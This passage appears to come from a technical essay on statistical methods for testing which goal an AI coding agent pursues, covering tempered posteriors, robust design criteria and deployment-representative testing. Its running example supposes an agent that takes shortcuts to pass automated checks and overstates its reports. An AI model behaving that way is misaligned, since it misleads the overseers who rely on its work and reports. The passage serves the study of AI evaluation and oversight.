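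Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions of LURE on four benchmarks where models wrote out full answers, and neither beat random testing on any of them. They attribute this to the weights. The surrogate often gave a low probability to questions that were difficult for the larger model, and when such a question was drawn, its large weight dominated the estimate. An adaptive rule based on a wrong list of goals should have the same problem, because it gives low scores to the situations where the list is most wrong.

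Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with stratified sampling. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied in meaning, gave more tests to the groups that seemed more uncertain, and required at least one test in each. They chose questions at random within each group and weighted each group's average by the group's size. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random testing. For the coding agent, the groups could be the three types of situation, so type 3 would always get at least one test.

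Predictions from a model that takes little compute to run can also reduce the noise without removing the weights. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to predict the answer to every question in the pool. The method subtracts the loss implied by each prediction from the observed loss, then adds back the average predicted loss for the whole pool. At best, this multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance. The method still mixes in a small share of random picks, and its bound on the variance gets worse as the smallest probability of picking a question falls.

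Poor predictions make such methods less precise but don't make the estimates wrong on average. In an experiment on surgical data, *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) deliberately used a misspecified linear model to choose which patients' outcomes to look up. With a budget of 304 outcomes, it still achieved an effective sample size of 362.

### Goals that the investigator thinks of later

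As the 2010 paper points out, weighted results are also unbiased for candidates that weren't on the list during testing, provided that every situation had some chance of being tested. An investigator who thinks of goal C after testing can therefore use the old results to compare it with A and B. But if they used the efficient split with no random tests, they have no type 3 results, which would have supplied most of the evidence for C over B.

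Even when every test has a positive probability of being chosen, the old results may include too few that are relevant to the new candidate. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) constructs a case with four clusters of points along a line, where the two classes alternate and each outer cluster contains only 1% of the points. A simple classifier can draw only one boundary, so it gets the outer clusters wrong, and the weighted algorithm makes most of its queries near the middle. A more flexible classifier, which could have classified all four clusters correctly, did worse when trained on these selected points than on the same number of random points, especially when the number was small. Weights correct the balance between regions but add no information about the neglected ones. With the efficient split and a 20% random share, an investigator who thinks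 of C after 100 tests would have about four type 3 results to check it against, compared with twenty under purely random testing.

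## Tempered and generalized belief updates

Importance weights make some results count for more than others. Tempering makes every result count for less. The investigator raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_\eta(g\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid g,x_i)^{\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting $\eta=0$ leaves belief unchanged. For values in between, each result moves the log-odds $\eta$ times as far as it would under ordinary updating. A worst-case analysis, in which an adversary may distort the model within limits, also leads to raising the likelihood to a power.

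### What a slower rate changes

In the coding example, nine shortcuts in ten type 1 tests multiply the odds of A against B by $9^8$, about 43 million. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is only $9^{0.8}$, about 5.8, so belief in A rises from 50% to 85%. But after 100 tests with 90 shortcuts, the odds are $9^8$ again. A fixed rate delays certainty but doesn't change which goal the investigator becomes certain of, because it scales every candidate's log-likelihood equally.

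An investigator could keep lowering the rate as results come in. With a rate of $1/n$ after $n$ tests, belief in A would stay near 85% however long the testing went on. The investigator would avoid false certainty but still favor A.

Tempering also does not change the candidates' predictions. Dividing $\beta$ by ten has the same effect on belief in type 1 situations, but it also makes both candidates predict noisier behavior. Under tempering, A still predicts overstated reports in 5% of type 3 situations, although the true rate is 60%.

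Suppose the investigator predicts behavior by averaging A's and B's predictions, weighted by belief. After ten type 1 tests at a rate of 0.1, the average divergence on the deployment mix is 0.447 nats, compared with 0.480 for an investigator certain of A. Before any tests, with belief evenly split, the divergence was 0.392. Tempering helps here only because it keeps the investigator closer to their initial beliefs.

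Tempering helps more against certainty that arises by chance. In Yang and Zhu's example, an observer watches tosses of a fair coin and considers two equally wrong hypotheses. At a rate of 0.1, the observer needs an imbalance between heads and tails ten times as large as under the standard update to become 99% sure of one of them. Typical imbalances grow only with the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching the same false certainty takes about a hundred times as many tosses.

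| Tosses | Chance that belief is between 1% and 99%, rate 1 | The same, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

When two goals fit about equally badly, a low rate can keep belief moderate for the whole investigation, since few investigators will run 10,000 tests of one agent. When the tests consistently favor one wrong goal, as in type 1, the same rate keeps belief moderate for only ten times as many tests.

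### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, generalized the idea by replacing the log-likelihood with any loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a candidate did on the data. They treat the choice of a new belief distribution $\nu$ as a decision, and pick the one that minimizes

$$\sum_g \nu(g)\,\ell(g,\text{data}) + D(\nu\,\|\,P).$$

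The first term is small when belief favors candidates that predicted well, and the second is small when belief stays close to the prior $P$. The solution is called the Gibbs posterior. With a weight $w$ on the loss, it is

$$P_w(g\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,e^{-w\,\ell(g,\text{data})}.$$

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $w=1$ gives Bayes' rule and any other $w$ gives a tempered posterior. Bissiri and colleagues proved that the second term must be the KL divergence for updating to be coherent. Updating is coherent if two results lead to the same belief whether the investigator processes them together or one after the other.

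In this framework, when every candidate is false, a candidate's prior probability is the degree of belief that it has the lowest expected loss. An investigator can therefore sensibly give A and B an even chance of being the better predictor. But the expected loss is still an average over the tests that the investigator ran, not over deployment.

Changing the loss would not help the investigator in type 1, because A's prediction there is exactly right, and any loss that rewards accurate probabilities is lowest on average for the right prediction. However, a different loss can limit the influence of single results, which is useful if some of them are recording errors. For a candidate that gave the observed behavior a probability of 0.001, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 nats, but the squared error is less than 1.

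But most losses have no natural scale. With squared error and $w=1$, nine shortcuts in ten type 1 tests give odds of about 600 to one for A. Some people define squared error as a sum over both possible outcomes, which doubles it and raises the odds to about 360,000 to one. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore requires calibrating the weight against the prior, because the results count as probabilities only if the user would be willing to bet at those odds.

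### When ordinary updating misses the best candidate

In the cases so far, a low rate has only slowed belief's convergence to the candidate that best fits the tests. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which ordinary updating doesn't converge to the best-fitting candidate but updating at a lower rate does.

Each data point depended on the toss of a fair coin. On heads, $x$ was uniform between −1 and 1, and $y$ was random noise around zero. On tails, both $x$ and $y$ were exactly zero. The learner considered polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its only error was to assume that the noise had the same variance everywhere. The correct curve, $y=0$, was among these polynomials and had substantial prior probability.

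The points at zero lie exactly on the correct curve, but with 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian updating still produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In similar experiments with separate random inputs in place of the powers of $x$, belief moved to more and more complex models as the amount of data grew. Theorems like Berk's don't cover this case. When the researchers removed the points at zero, ordinary updating worked well.

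This happens because a mixture of candidates can predict better than any one of them. Curves that agree at $x=0$ and spread out elsewhere together imitate the true noise, which is absent at zero and present everywhere else. The mixture earns a better logarithmic score than the best single candidate, so belief stays with the complex curves, although each describes the average $y$ poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that ordinary updating is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score, but it is a problem for someone who wants the right curve.

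A short list of fully specified goals is less vulnerable to this failure because it doesn't include ever more complex candidates. A list of goals with many adjustable parameters could be more vulnerable.

### Choosing the rate

SafeBayes, the method that Grünwald and van Ommen propose, learns $\eta$ from how well each rate would have predicted the data in sequence. The learner tries several rates, none above 1. For each rate, it goes through the results in order, uses the earlier ones to form a belief, and adds up the loss on the next:

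$$S(\eta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_g P_\eta(g\mid \text{first } i-1 \text{ results})\,\big[-\ln P(y_i\mid g,x_i)\big].$$

It then keeps the rate with the smallest total. The formula averages the candidates' losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian prediction averages their probabilities and then takes the loss. The total therefore doesn't reward a mixture for predicting better than its members, and it is large for a rate that leaves belief spread over many poor candidates.

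With 100 points from the polynomial problem, SafeBayes chose a learning rate $\eta$ of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Cross-validation and standard model-selection criteria also had serious problems on these data. Learning $\eta$ by Bayesian methods failed because it did not slow the updating nearly enough.

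SafeBayes would not slow the investigator's updates in the coding example. Suppose the fifth of ten type 1 tests is the one without a shortcut. The total loss is 4.6 nats at a rate of 1 and 9.1 at a rate of 0.1, so SafeBayes favors a rate of 1. A predicts type 1 behavior correctly, so moving to A as fast as possible gives the best sequence of predictions. SafeBayes doesn't help choose a rate in the coin problem either, because both hypotheses lose 0.714 nats per toss on average and the expected total is therefore the same at every rate.

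Overstall and colleagues list three other ways to set the weight, all from the published version of Bissiri and colleagues' paper:

- Fix how much information the prior contributes relative to the data, for example a fraction $1/n$.
- Match the spread of the posterior to the spread that a classical estimate would show if someone repeated the experiment many times.
- Treat the weight as unknown and give it a prior of its own.

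They compared versions of the last two methods in simulations of up to 200 observations, and matching the spread worked better. Giving the weight a prior produced 95% intervals that were too wide, and their coverage did not approach 95% as the data grew, because this method estimated the noise from a regression that was wrong.

With count data, the rate can have a clear justification. The usual Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Overstall and colleagues estimate from the data how far the variance exceeds the mean and set the rate accordingly, so a variance three times the mean gives a rate of one third. An investigator who runs many nearly identical prompts has a similar reason to temper, since the results may carry less information than the same number of independent tests. This corrects for overcounted evidence but does not correct for the true goal being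 missing from the candidates.

### Designing tests for a Gibbs posterior

Expected information gain (EIG) averages over the outcomes that the candidates predict. A Gibbs posterior may have no model of the outcomes, so Overstall and colleagues average over a separate "designer distribution", which describes how the results might turn out. The investigator uses this distribution only for planning, so it can be too flexible to be useful in the analysis. The method repeatedly draws a possible true behavior from this distribution, finds the candidate that fits that behavior best on average over the planned tests, and then simulates results. A design's score reflects how much belief the best-fitting candidate receives from the simulated results, averaged over the draws.

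In the coding example, the designer distribution could treat the shortcut rate in each type as a separate unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table shows the expected gain in log belief, in nats, from one test at equal priors and a learning rate of 1. The two columns use different definitions of the best candidate.

| Test | Best candidate for that type of test | Best candidate for the deployment mix |
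|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.038 | −0.379 |
| Type 2 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 0 |

Type 1 tests lose the large advantage they had under EIG. A type 1 result moves belief to 90%, but under the designer distribution it favors the better candidate for type 1 only 75% of the time, and the better candidate for deployment only 56% of the time. On average, a type 1 test therefore leaves the investigator worse informed about which goal better predicts deployment.

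The first column corresponds to the standard form of the method, in which the target depends on the design. Overstall and colleagues call this dependence unattractive and suggest fixing a target that is meaningful in its own right, as in the second column. The results in the first column are also sensitive to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, type 1 again has the larger gain, 0.049 against 0.010 for type 2.

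Type 3 scores zero in both columns, although the designer distribution allows any rate of overstated reports. The method updates belief about which listed candidate fits best, and a type 3 result cannot change that belief.

The Gibbs designs in the paper differ from conventional ones mainly by including more repeated runs. In one example with 16 runs and a ten-parameter model, the conventional design used 16 different settings. The Gibbs design used ten settings and six repeats, because repeats give an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the model. The Gibbs design was still 85% efficient by the conventional criterion. The conventional design was 69% efficient by one version of the Gibbs criterion and 0% by another, which requires repeats to estimate the noise. For count data, the Gibbs design also put some runs inside the range of settings, while the conventional design used only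 the extremes.

### The Gibbs expected information gain

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, do without a designer distribution. They argue that an investigator can rarely be sure of having one close to the truth. Their Gibbs EIG uses the loss both to update belief and to weight the possible outcomes:

$$\mathrm{GEIG}(x)=\sum_y \frac{m(y,x)}{\sum_{y'}m(y',x)}\,D\big(P_w(\cdot\mid y,x)\,\|\,P\big),\qquad m(y,x)=\sum_g P(g)\,e^{-w\,\ell(g;x,y)}.$$

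Suspect outcomes that the loss downweights also have less influence on which tests are chosen. With the logarithmic loss and $w=1$, the formula is the ordinary expected information gain (EIG).

At a rate of 0.1 with equal priors, the Gibbs EIG in the coding example is 0.0060 nats for a type 1 test and 0.0002 nats for a type 2 test. It is still zero for a type 3 test, because any loss based only on the candidates' predictions and the outcome is the same for every candidate and cancels from the update.

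Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. In one, the learner took 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources on a plane. In the corrupted version of this problem, each measurement had a 30% chance of being far too low. Besides tempering, they used a robust loss that gives less weight to observations far from the learner's current predictions. The errors below are distances between predicted and true outcomes, so zero is a perfect match.

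| Choice of tests | Update | Error, corrupted data | Error, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | Bayes | 0.124 | 0.0001 |
| Gibbs EIG | Tempered, rate 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.0028 |
| Random | Robust loss | 0.065 | 0.0502 |
| EIG | Robust loss | 0.051 | 0.0030 |
| Gibbs EIG | Robust loss | 0.039 | 0.0011 |

Most of the improvement came from the update. Changing only the loss, while keeping the ordinary EIG, reduced the error from 0.124 to 0.051. The further drop to 0.039 is about as large as the uncertainty from 20 simulated runs.

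The problem closest to goal testing was learning an agent's preferences from ten choices between two baskets of goods. The robust loss was unavailable there, so the researchers used tempering at a rate of 0.6. With 40% of the answers corrupted, the prediction error was 0.205 for ordinary adaptive testing, 0.150 for the Gibbs version, and 0.155 for random tests with the same tempered update. Random tests also did at least as well as ordinary adaptive testing when the model was correct, with an error of 0.131 against 0.144, so the results on this problem give little reason to choose tests adaptively.

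In the other two problems, the results depended heavily on the learning rate. In a drug-concentration problem with half of the data corrupted, ordinary adaptive testing had an error of 0.516, while the Gibbs version with the robust loss had an error of 0.367 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.732 at a rate of 0.8. In a linear regression where the prior was far from the truth, tempering at 0.4 raised the error from 0.134 to 0.404 with a correct model, and from 0.548 to 0.688 with corrupted data. A low rate keeps beliefs closer to the prior, even when the prior is wrong. Barlas and colleagues note that most methods for choosing the rate need data that an investigator doesn't yet have when planning the first test.

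These experiments all concern outliers or a wrong noise distribution, and the researchers explicitly exclude errors in the form of the model itself. In their simulations, the true locations or preferences were always among the learner's candidates, and the learner had to avoid being misled by bad observations. An investigator whose candidates omit the agent's true goal has the opposite problem. The overstated reports in type 3 are accurate observations of what the agent does. A loss that treats surprising results as contamination would discount these reports, even though they are the best evidence that neither A nor B is right.

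## Design criteria that allow for a wrong candidate set

Tempering changes what the investigator concludes from a result, and the investigator can also allow for a wrong candidate set when choosing tests. Expected information gain (EIG) uses the candidates both to predict how the agent will behave and to calculate how the investigator's beliefs will change. Several newer criteria rely less on the candidates for one or both of these steps.

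The simplest remedy that Huan and colleagues describe is to augment the model, for example by increasing its noise to account for its errors. In the coding example, this leaves the EIG of a type 3 test at zero, as lowering $\beta$ did, because noise that affects both candidates equally can't make their predictions differ.

### Planning with an alternative model

In 2022, Overstall and McGree proposed planning an experiment with one model and analyzing it with another, in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*. The value of a test is then

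$$U(x)=\sum_y r(y\mid x)\,u(y,x),$$

where $r$ is the alternative model's prediction and $u$ is the value of result $y$, calculated with the model that the investigator will fit. Like the designer distribution in a Gibbs design, the alternative model need not name a goal and can treat every shortcut rate as unknown.

If $u$ is the information gained about A and B, any movement of belief between them counts as progress, and the alternative model makes no difference in the coding example. At equal priors, a type 1 test raises belief in one candidate to 90% whatever the agent does, so the gain is 0.368 nats under any $r$.

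### Expected generalized information gain

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, count a change of belief as progress only if it moves toward the truth. If $p^*$ is the true joint distribution of the unknown $g$ and the behavior $y$, the expected generalized information gain (EGIG) is

$$\mathrm{EGIG}(x)=\sum_{g,y}p^*(g,y\mid x)\ln\frac{P(g\mid y,x)}{P(g)}=\sum_{g,y}p^*(g,y\mid x)\ln\frac{P(y\mid g,x)}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

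This quantity is the average increase in the log probability that the investigator assigns to the right answer. It equals the expected information gain (EIG) when the investigator's model is correct, but it can be negative when the model is wrong.

The formula requires both models to be about the same unknown, so an investigator whose list omits the true goal must decide what counts as the right answer. Suppose the agent's goal is C and the investigator wants the candidate that better predicts the agent's behavior in deployment, which is B. The EGIG is then −1.39 nats for a type 1 test and 0.10 nats for a type 2 test, so the investigator should choose type 2.

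They would need to know C's behavior to calculate these figures, but they could reach the same decision by treating every shortcut rate as equally likely. The EGIG is then −0.379 for type 1 and 0.077 for type 2, the same as the gains calculated earlier for the Gibbs design that targets the deployment mix.

Catanach and Das suggest two ways to deal with an unknown truth. The investigator can specify a set of plausible true models, or measure how fast the EGIG changes as the truth moves away from the assumed model. They tried the second on a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, comparing designs that differed in which combination of measurements an added sensor reported. The EGIG's sensitivity to such a change in the truth varied by about a factor of four across designs, while the EIG varied much less. Choosing a design with slightly lower EIG could therefore make the experiment considerably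 more robust.

Neither approach would select a type 3 test. When A and B both predict $q(y)$, the ratio $P(y\mid g,x)/P(y\mid x)$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, whatever $p^*$ is. The sensitivity is also zero, so type 3 would look perfectly robust.

### When a more informative test does harm

Under the candidates' predictions, adding noise to the results of a type 1 test can reproduce the results of a type 2 test. This makes the type 1 test more informative in the sense introduced by the statistician David Blackwell. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that one test is more informative than another in this sense exactly when every decision maker would find it at least as good, whatever they have to decide.

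*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this ordering fails when the model is wrong. The designs ranked most informative can then amplify bias and produce confident but incorrect conclusions.

The coding example can illustrate this with a right goal and a wrong prediction. Suppose the agent's goal is B, but when only automated tests check its work, it assumes the user asked it to pass them. It then takes the shortcut in 90% of type 1 tests, while the investigator expects 10%. The investigator can see either the accurate result of each test or a record that a program has reversed with a known probability.

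| Record of a type 1 result | EIG | Average belief in B after one test | EGIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.368 | 18% | −1.39 |
| Reversed with probability 0.375 | 0.020 | 48% | −0.06 |
| Reversed with probability 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Although the accurate record is the most informative by Blackwell's definition, it does the most damage, and the investigator would be better off with a record of pure noise.

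Economists have studied similar reversals. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, derive conditions under which incorrect beliefs or misperceived information can change or even reverse the ranking of experiments by expected utility.

Callahan and Catanach replace the classical axioms for measures of information with a more general set that allows for misspecification. EGIG violates the classical axioms, including Blackwell's ordering, which requires that a more informative experiment never score lower. They had to drop that rule because, as the table shows, any score that ranked the accurate record highest would select the most misleading test. They prove that EGIG satisfies the new axioms as a criterion that penalizes errors of inference, and they derive a second measure that penalizes errors in the model. When the model is correct, EGIG becomes EIG and Blackwell's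 ordering holds again.

### Planning for the worst case

An investigator who can't describe the truth might instead guard against a range of possibilities. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game against an adversary called nature. The investigator chooses how to select tests, and nature then chooses the distribution $q(g,y\mid x)$ that generates goals and behavior, aiming to minimize what the investigator can learn. The average KL divergence of $q$ from the investigator's model can't exceed a limit $\rho$.

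The value of a test in this game is

$$I_\alpha(x)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y\Big(\sum_g P(g)\,P(y\mid g,x)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value approaches the EIG, and as it approaches 0, no test is worth anything. In the coding example, a budget of 0.51 nats would already let nature make the results of type 1 tests independent of the agent's goal.

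The game also determines how the investigator should update. Nature's best choice is a compromise between the investigator's model and a distribution in which behavior reveals nothing about the goal:

$$q^*(g,y\mid x)\propto\big[P(g)\,p_\alpha(y\mid x)\big]^{1-\alpha}\big[P(g)\,P(y\mid g,x)\big]^{\alpha}.$$

Here $p_\alpha$ is a distribution over behavior alone, so once the investigator has observed $y$, its factor is the same for every goal and cancels. This leaves $P(g)\,P(y\mid g,x)^\alpha$, the tempered posterior with learning rate $\alpha$. Abdulsamad and colleagues thus derive from a single worst-case problem the combination that the Gibbs EIG assumes.

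Guarding against the worst case, however, slightly strengthens the preference for type 1 tests. At equal priors and $\alpha=0.5$, a type 1 test is worth 0.223 nats and a type 2 test 0.010. At the more cautious $\alpha=0.1$, the values are 0.050 and 0.002, so type 1 is worth about 25 times as much as type 2, compared with 18 times under EIG. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that this measure respects Blackwell's ordering, so it can never rank type 2 above type 1.

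The value of a type 3 test is still zero. If both candidates predict $q(y)$, the inner sum is $q(y)^\alpha$. Raising it to the power $1/\alpha$ gives $q(y)$, which sums to 1 over outcomes, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Nature, the adversary, could use 1.14 nats of its budget to raise the rate of overstated reports to 60%, but this would remove no information about A and B, because type 3 contains none. Nature therefore uses its budget on the informative tests and leaves the situations where the candidates share an error unchanged.

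The earlier *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac) lets the adversary distort only the prior. This can't help with type 3 either, because the EIG in that case is zero for every prior.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their criterion on two simulated problems. In a linear regression, the true noise produced more extreme values than the model assumed. In an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, the results varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimates.

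| Problem | Random design, Bayes | EIG design, Bayes | Random design, tempered | Maximin design, tempered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression ($\alpha=0.056$) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| A/B test ($\alpha=0.115$) | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

The maximin method barely improved on EIG with ordinary updating in the regression, but it reduced the error by about a third in the A/B test. Tempering alone accounted for roughly half of that reduction.

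Greater caution did not lead to more varied tests. In a version of the A/B test with 100 subjects, EIG put 41 in one group and 59 in the other. With $\alpha$ at 0.147 or below, the maximin criterion put all 100 in the same group. This gave a lower average error than EIG at all but the smallest of these values, but it produced no data about the other group.

In both problems, the model had the right parameters and only the noise was wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too conservative and leave open how to adjust $\alpha$ as results come in.

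### Expected discriminatory information

Catanach and Das also propose a criterion for detecting a wrong model. The expected discriminatory information (EDI) compares predictions of behavior directly, without asking what the behavior implies about the candidates:

$$\mathrm{EDI}(x)=D\big(p^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p^*(\cdot\mid x)$ is the agent's true behavior and $P(\cdot\mid x)$ is the candidates' combined prediction. Because the comparison concerns only behavior, the alternative model can have different unknowns from the investigator's model.

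With C as the alternative and equal belief in A and B, the EDI is 0.368 nats for type 1, 0.193 for type 2 and 1.14 for type 3. The candidates' agreement on type 3 no longer makes its score zero, because the formula compares their shared prediction of 0.05 with C's 0.6.

An investigator who has never thought of C can average the EDI over many alternatives. Catanach and Das do this for a mass on a spring that may be attached to a second, hidden mass. They don't know how stiff the hidden mass's other spring is, so they average over a range of values. Measuring only the known mass's velocity gives the highest EIG, but measuring a mixture of velocity and position is better for detecting the hidden mass. As the unknown spring gets stiffer, the two-mass system behaves more like a single mass and the EDI shrinks.

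For the coding agent, the investigator could average over every possible shortcut rate. If the candidates jointly predict a rate of $\bar q$, the average EDI is

$$-\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln \bar q-\tfrac12\ln(1-\bar q).$$

This gives 0.193 nats for types 1 and 2, where $\bar q=0.5$, and 1.02 nats for type 3, where $\bar q=0.05$. The investigator would therefore start with type 3. If the shared prediction proved right, they would soon switch to other types. After 20 type 3 tests with one overstated report, the average EDI of another type 3 test would be only 0.035.

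The averaged score favors situations where the candidates share a confident prediction, whether or not that prediction is likely to be wrong. If A and B both gave some behavior a probability of 0.001, testing for it would score 2.95, almost three times the score of type 3, even if the situation hardly ever arose, and there could be thousands of such situations. Multiplying each score by the situation's share of deployment would put type 3 ahead of the rare ones, but the investigator would still need a reason to think some alternatives more plausible than others.

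### Requiring one candidate to explain every result

EDI can also mistake uncertainty between the candidates for misfit. In type 1, A predicts C's behavior perfectly, but the EDI is 0.368 because the investigator still gives half of their belief to B. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, avoid this by comparing the alternative with the best single candidate. In the notation used here, if $w(x)$ is the share of tests in situation $x$ and $q$ is the alternative's prediction, their score is

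$$J(w)=\min_g\sum_x w(x)\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid g,x)\big).$$

The minimum over candidates is taken after summing over tests, so a single candidate must explain all the results. With C as the alternative, $J$ is 0 for type 1 tests alone, 0.092 for type 2 alone and 1.14 for type 3 alone. A design with 12% type 1 tests and 88% type 2 tests scores 0.291, more than three times as much as type 2 alone, because A explains the type 1 results and B nearly explains the type 2 results, but neither explains both. An investigator who uses both types can therefore find evidence against every candidate without type 3 tests, although type 3 tests would provide it much sooner.

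Ma and colleagues used the score in a program that proposes both a change to a model and an experiment to test whether the change is needed. A separate statistical test determines when to reject the current model. They tried the program on 400 simulated dynamical systems, with at most 32 experiments on each.

| Method | Systems with the mechanism recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread tests | 47.0% |
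| Candidate disagreement | 57.8% |
| The same rejection test, with changes and experiments proposed separately | 79.5% |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 89.5% |
| Ma and colleagues' method, refitting the model to each experiment | 70.5% |

Choosing tests by disagreement worked better than spreading them evenly, so disagreement has some value even when a model may be incomplete. The last row shows that it is important to require one set of parameters to explain every result.

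The method needs a library of possible changes, such as adding an outside force or a dependence on past states. Ma and colleagues trained the program on 2,000 systems whose mechanisms they knew. They also tested it on 200 other systems whose mechanisms were outside the library. It reported that the library was insufficient in 88% of these cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. Nobody has a comparable collection of trained agents whose goals are known.

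### Representative and de-amplifying tests

Another group of researchers began with the error that matters in deployment. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split it into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best one in the model class for the deployment mix, and $\hat f$ the one that the learner has reached. Averaged over deployment, the squared error is

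$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

The error has three terms: the misspecification bias, the estimation bias, and the interaction between them. More data cannot reduce the misspecification bias. The interaction increases the error if the two biases point in the same direction and reduces it if they point in opposite directions. If the model is correct, only the estimation bias remains.

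In the coding example, the functions are shortcut rates. The truth is C, the best candidate is B, and the investigator has settled on A. Each entry below includes the type's share of deployment.

| Part of the squared error | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification bias (B against C) | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.0605 | 0.1225 |
| Estimation bias (A against B) | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.062 |
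| Interaction | −0.064 | 0.060 | 0 | −0.004 |
| Total error of A | 0 | 0.120 | 0.0605 | 0.1805 |

Choosing A instead of B removes B's error in type 1 but quadruples the error in type 2. The error in type 3 is entirely misspecification bias. Better tests could lead the investigator to B and reduce the total to 0.1225, but only a new candidate could reduce the error in type 3.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the largest ratio of a situation's share of deployment to its share of the tests. If the investigator never tests type 3, this ratio is infinite, so the bound does not limit the error.

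Their first criterion therefore multiplies the EIG by a measure of representativeness:

$$\text{R-I}(x)=\mathrm{EIG}(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{x\},d)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,d)}\right).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions, here between the tests so far, $h$, and the deployment mix, $d$. The factor in parentheses is larger for tests that bring $h$ closer to $d$, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight this gets.

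Choosing tests for representativeness alone would soon lead to type 3. If the three types count as equally different from one another, an investigator who starts with a type 1 test and then always reduces the MMD as much as possible runs three type 2 tests and then a type 3 test. In the R-I score, though, type 3 gets no credit for representativeness because its EIG is zero. At $\lambda=0.5$, the investigator keeps choosing type 1 forever. At $\lambda=1$, they run six type 2 tests after the first type 1 test. Another test of either type would then move the mix away from deployment, so types 1 and 2 both have negative scores, and the investigator chooses type 3 for the eighth test because its score is zero.

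The full criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies R-I by a factor intended to favor de-amplifying tests. The most useful tests are in situations where estimation bias adds to misspecification bias, because correcting the estimate there helps most. Tang and colleagues can't identify these situations directly without knowing the truth, so they train a second function, $g$, to fit the data while differing from the learner's predictions, and favor situations where the two differ greatly.

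But a large disagreement doesn't show whether the two biases add up or cancel, so their theorem that a large disagreement identifies de-amplifying tests can't hold in general. In the coding example, even a perfect $g$, equal to B, would differ from A by 0.8 in type 1 and by 0.2 in type 2, so the factor would favor type 1, where the biases cancel, over type 2, where they add up.

R-IDeA nevertheless performed best in all three simulated problems in the paper. When the learner fitted a line to a curve, R-I also predicted better than EIG and random choice. In the other two problems, locating signal sources and measuring drug concentrations, R-IDeA had the lowest error although its tests were the least representative of deployment, so representativeness can't explain its whole advantage. But with $\lambda=0.25$ and a more severely wrong regression model, both new criteria did worse than random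 choice.

### What each criterion requires

EIG, EGIG and the maximin value all depend on how a result changes belief between A and B, so a type 3 test cannot score higher than no test on any of them. EDI and $J$ give type 3 tests a positive score because they compare predicted behavior with an alternative. The table gives each score in nats at equal priors, except for R-I, where it gives the sign at the eighth test with $\lambda=1$.

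| Criterion | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | What the investigator must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0 | The candidates' predictions |
| EGIG, for an agent with goal C | −1.39 | 0.10 | 0 | Plausible true models, and which candidate is right under each |
| Maximin, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.223 | 0.010 | 0 | A limit on how wrong the model can be |
| EDI, averaged over all rates | 0.193 | 0.193 | 1.02 | A range of alternative behavior |
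| $J$, with C as the alternative | 0 | 0.092 | 1.14 | Specific alternatives, or a library that generates them |
| R-I | negative | negative | 0 | A sample of deployment situations and a value for $\lambda$ |

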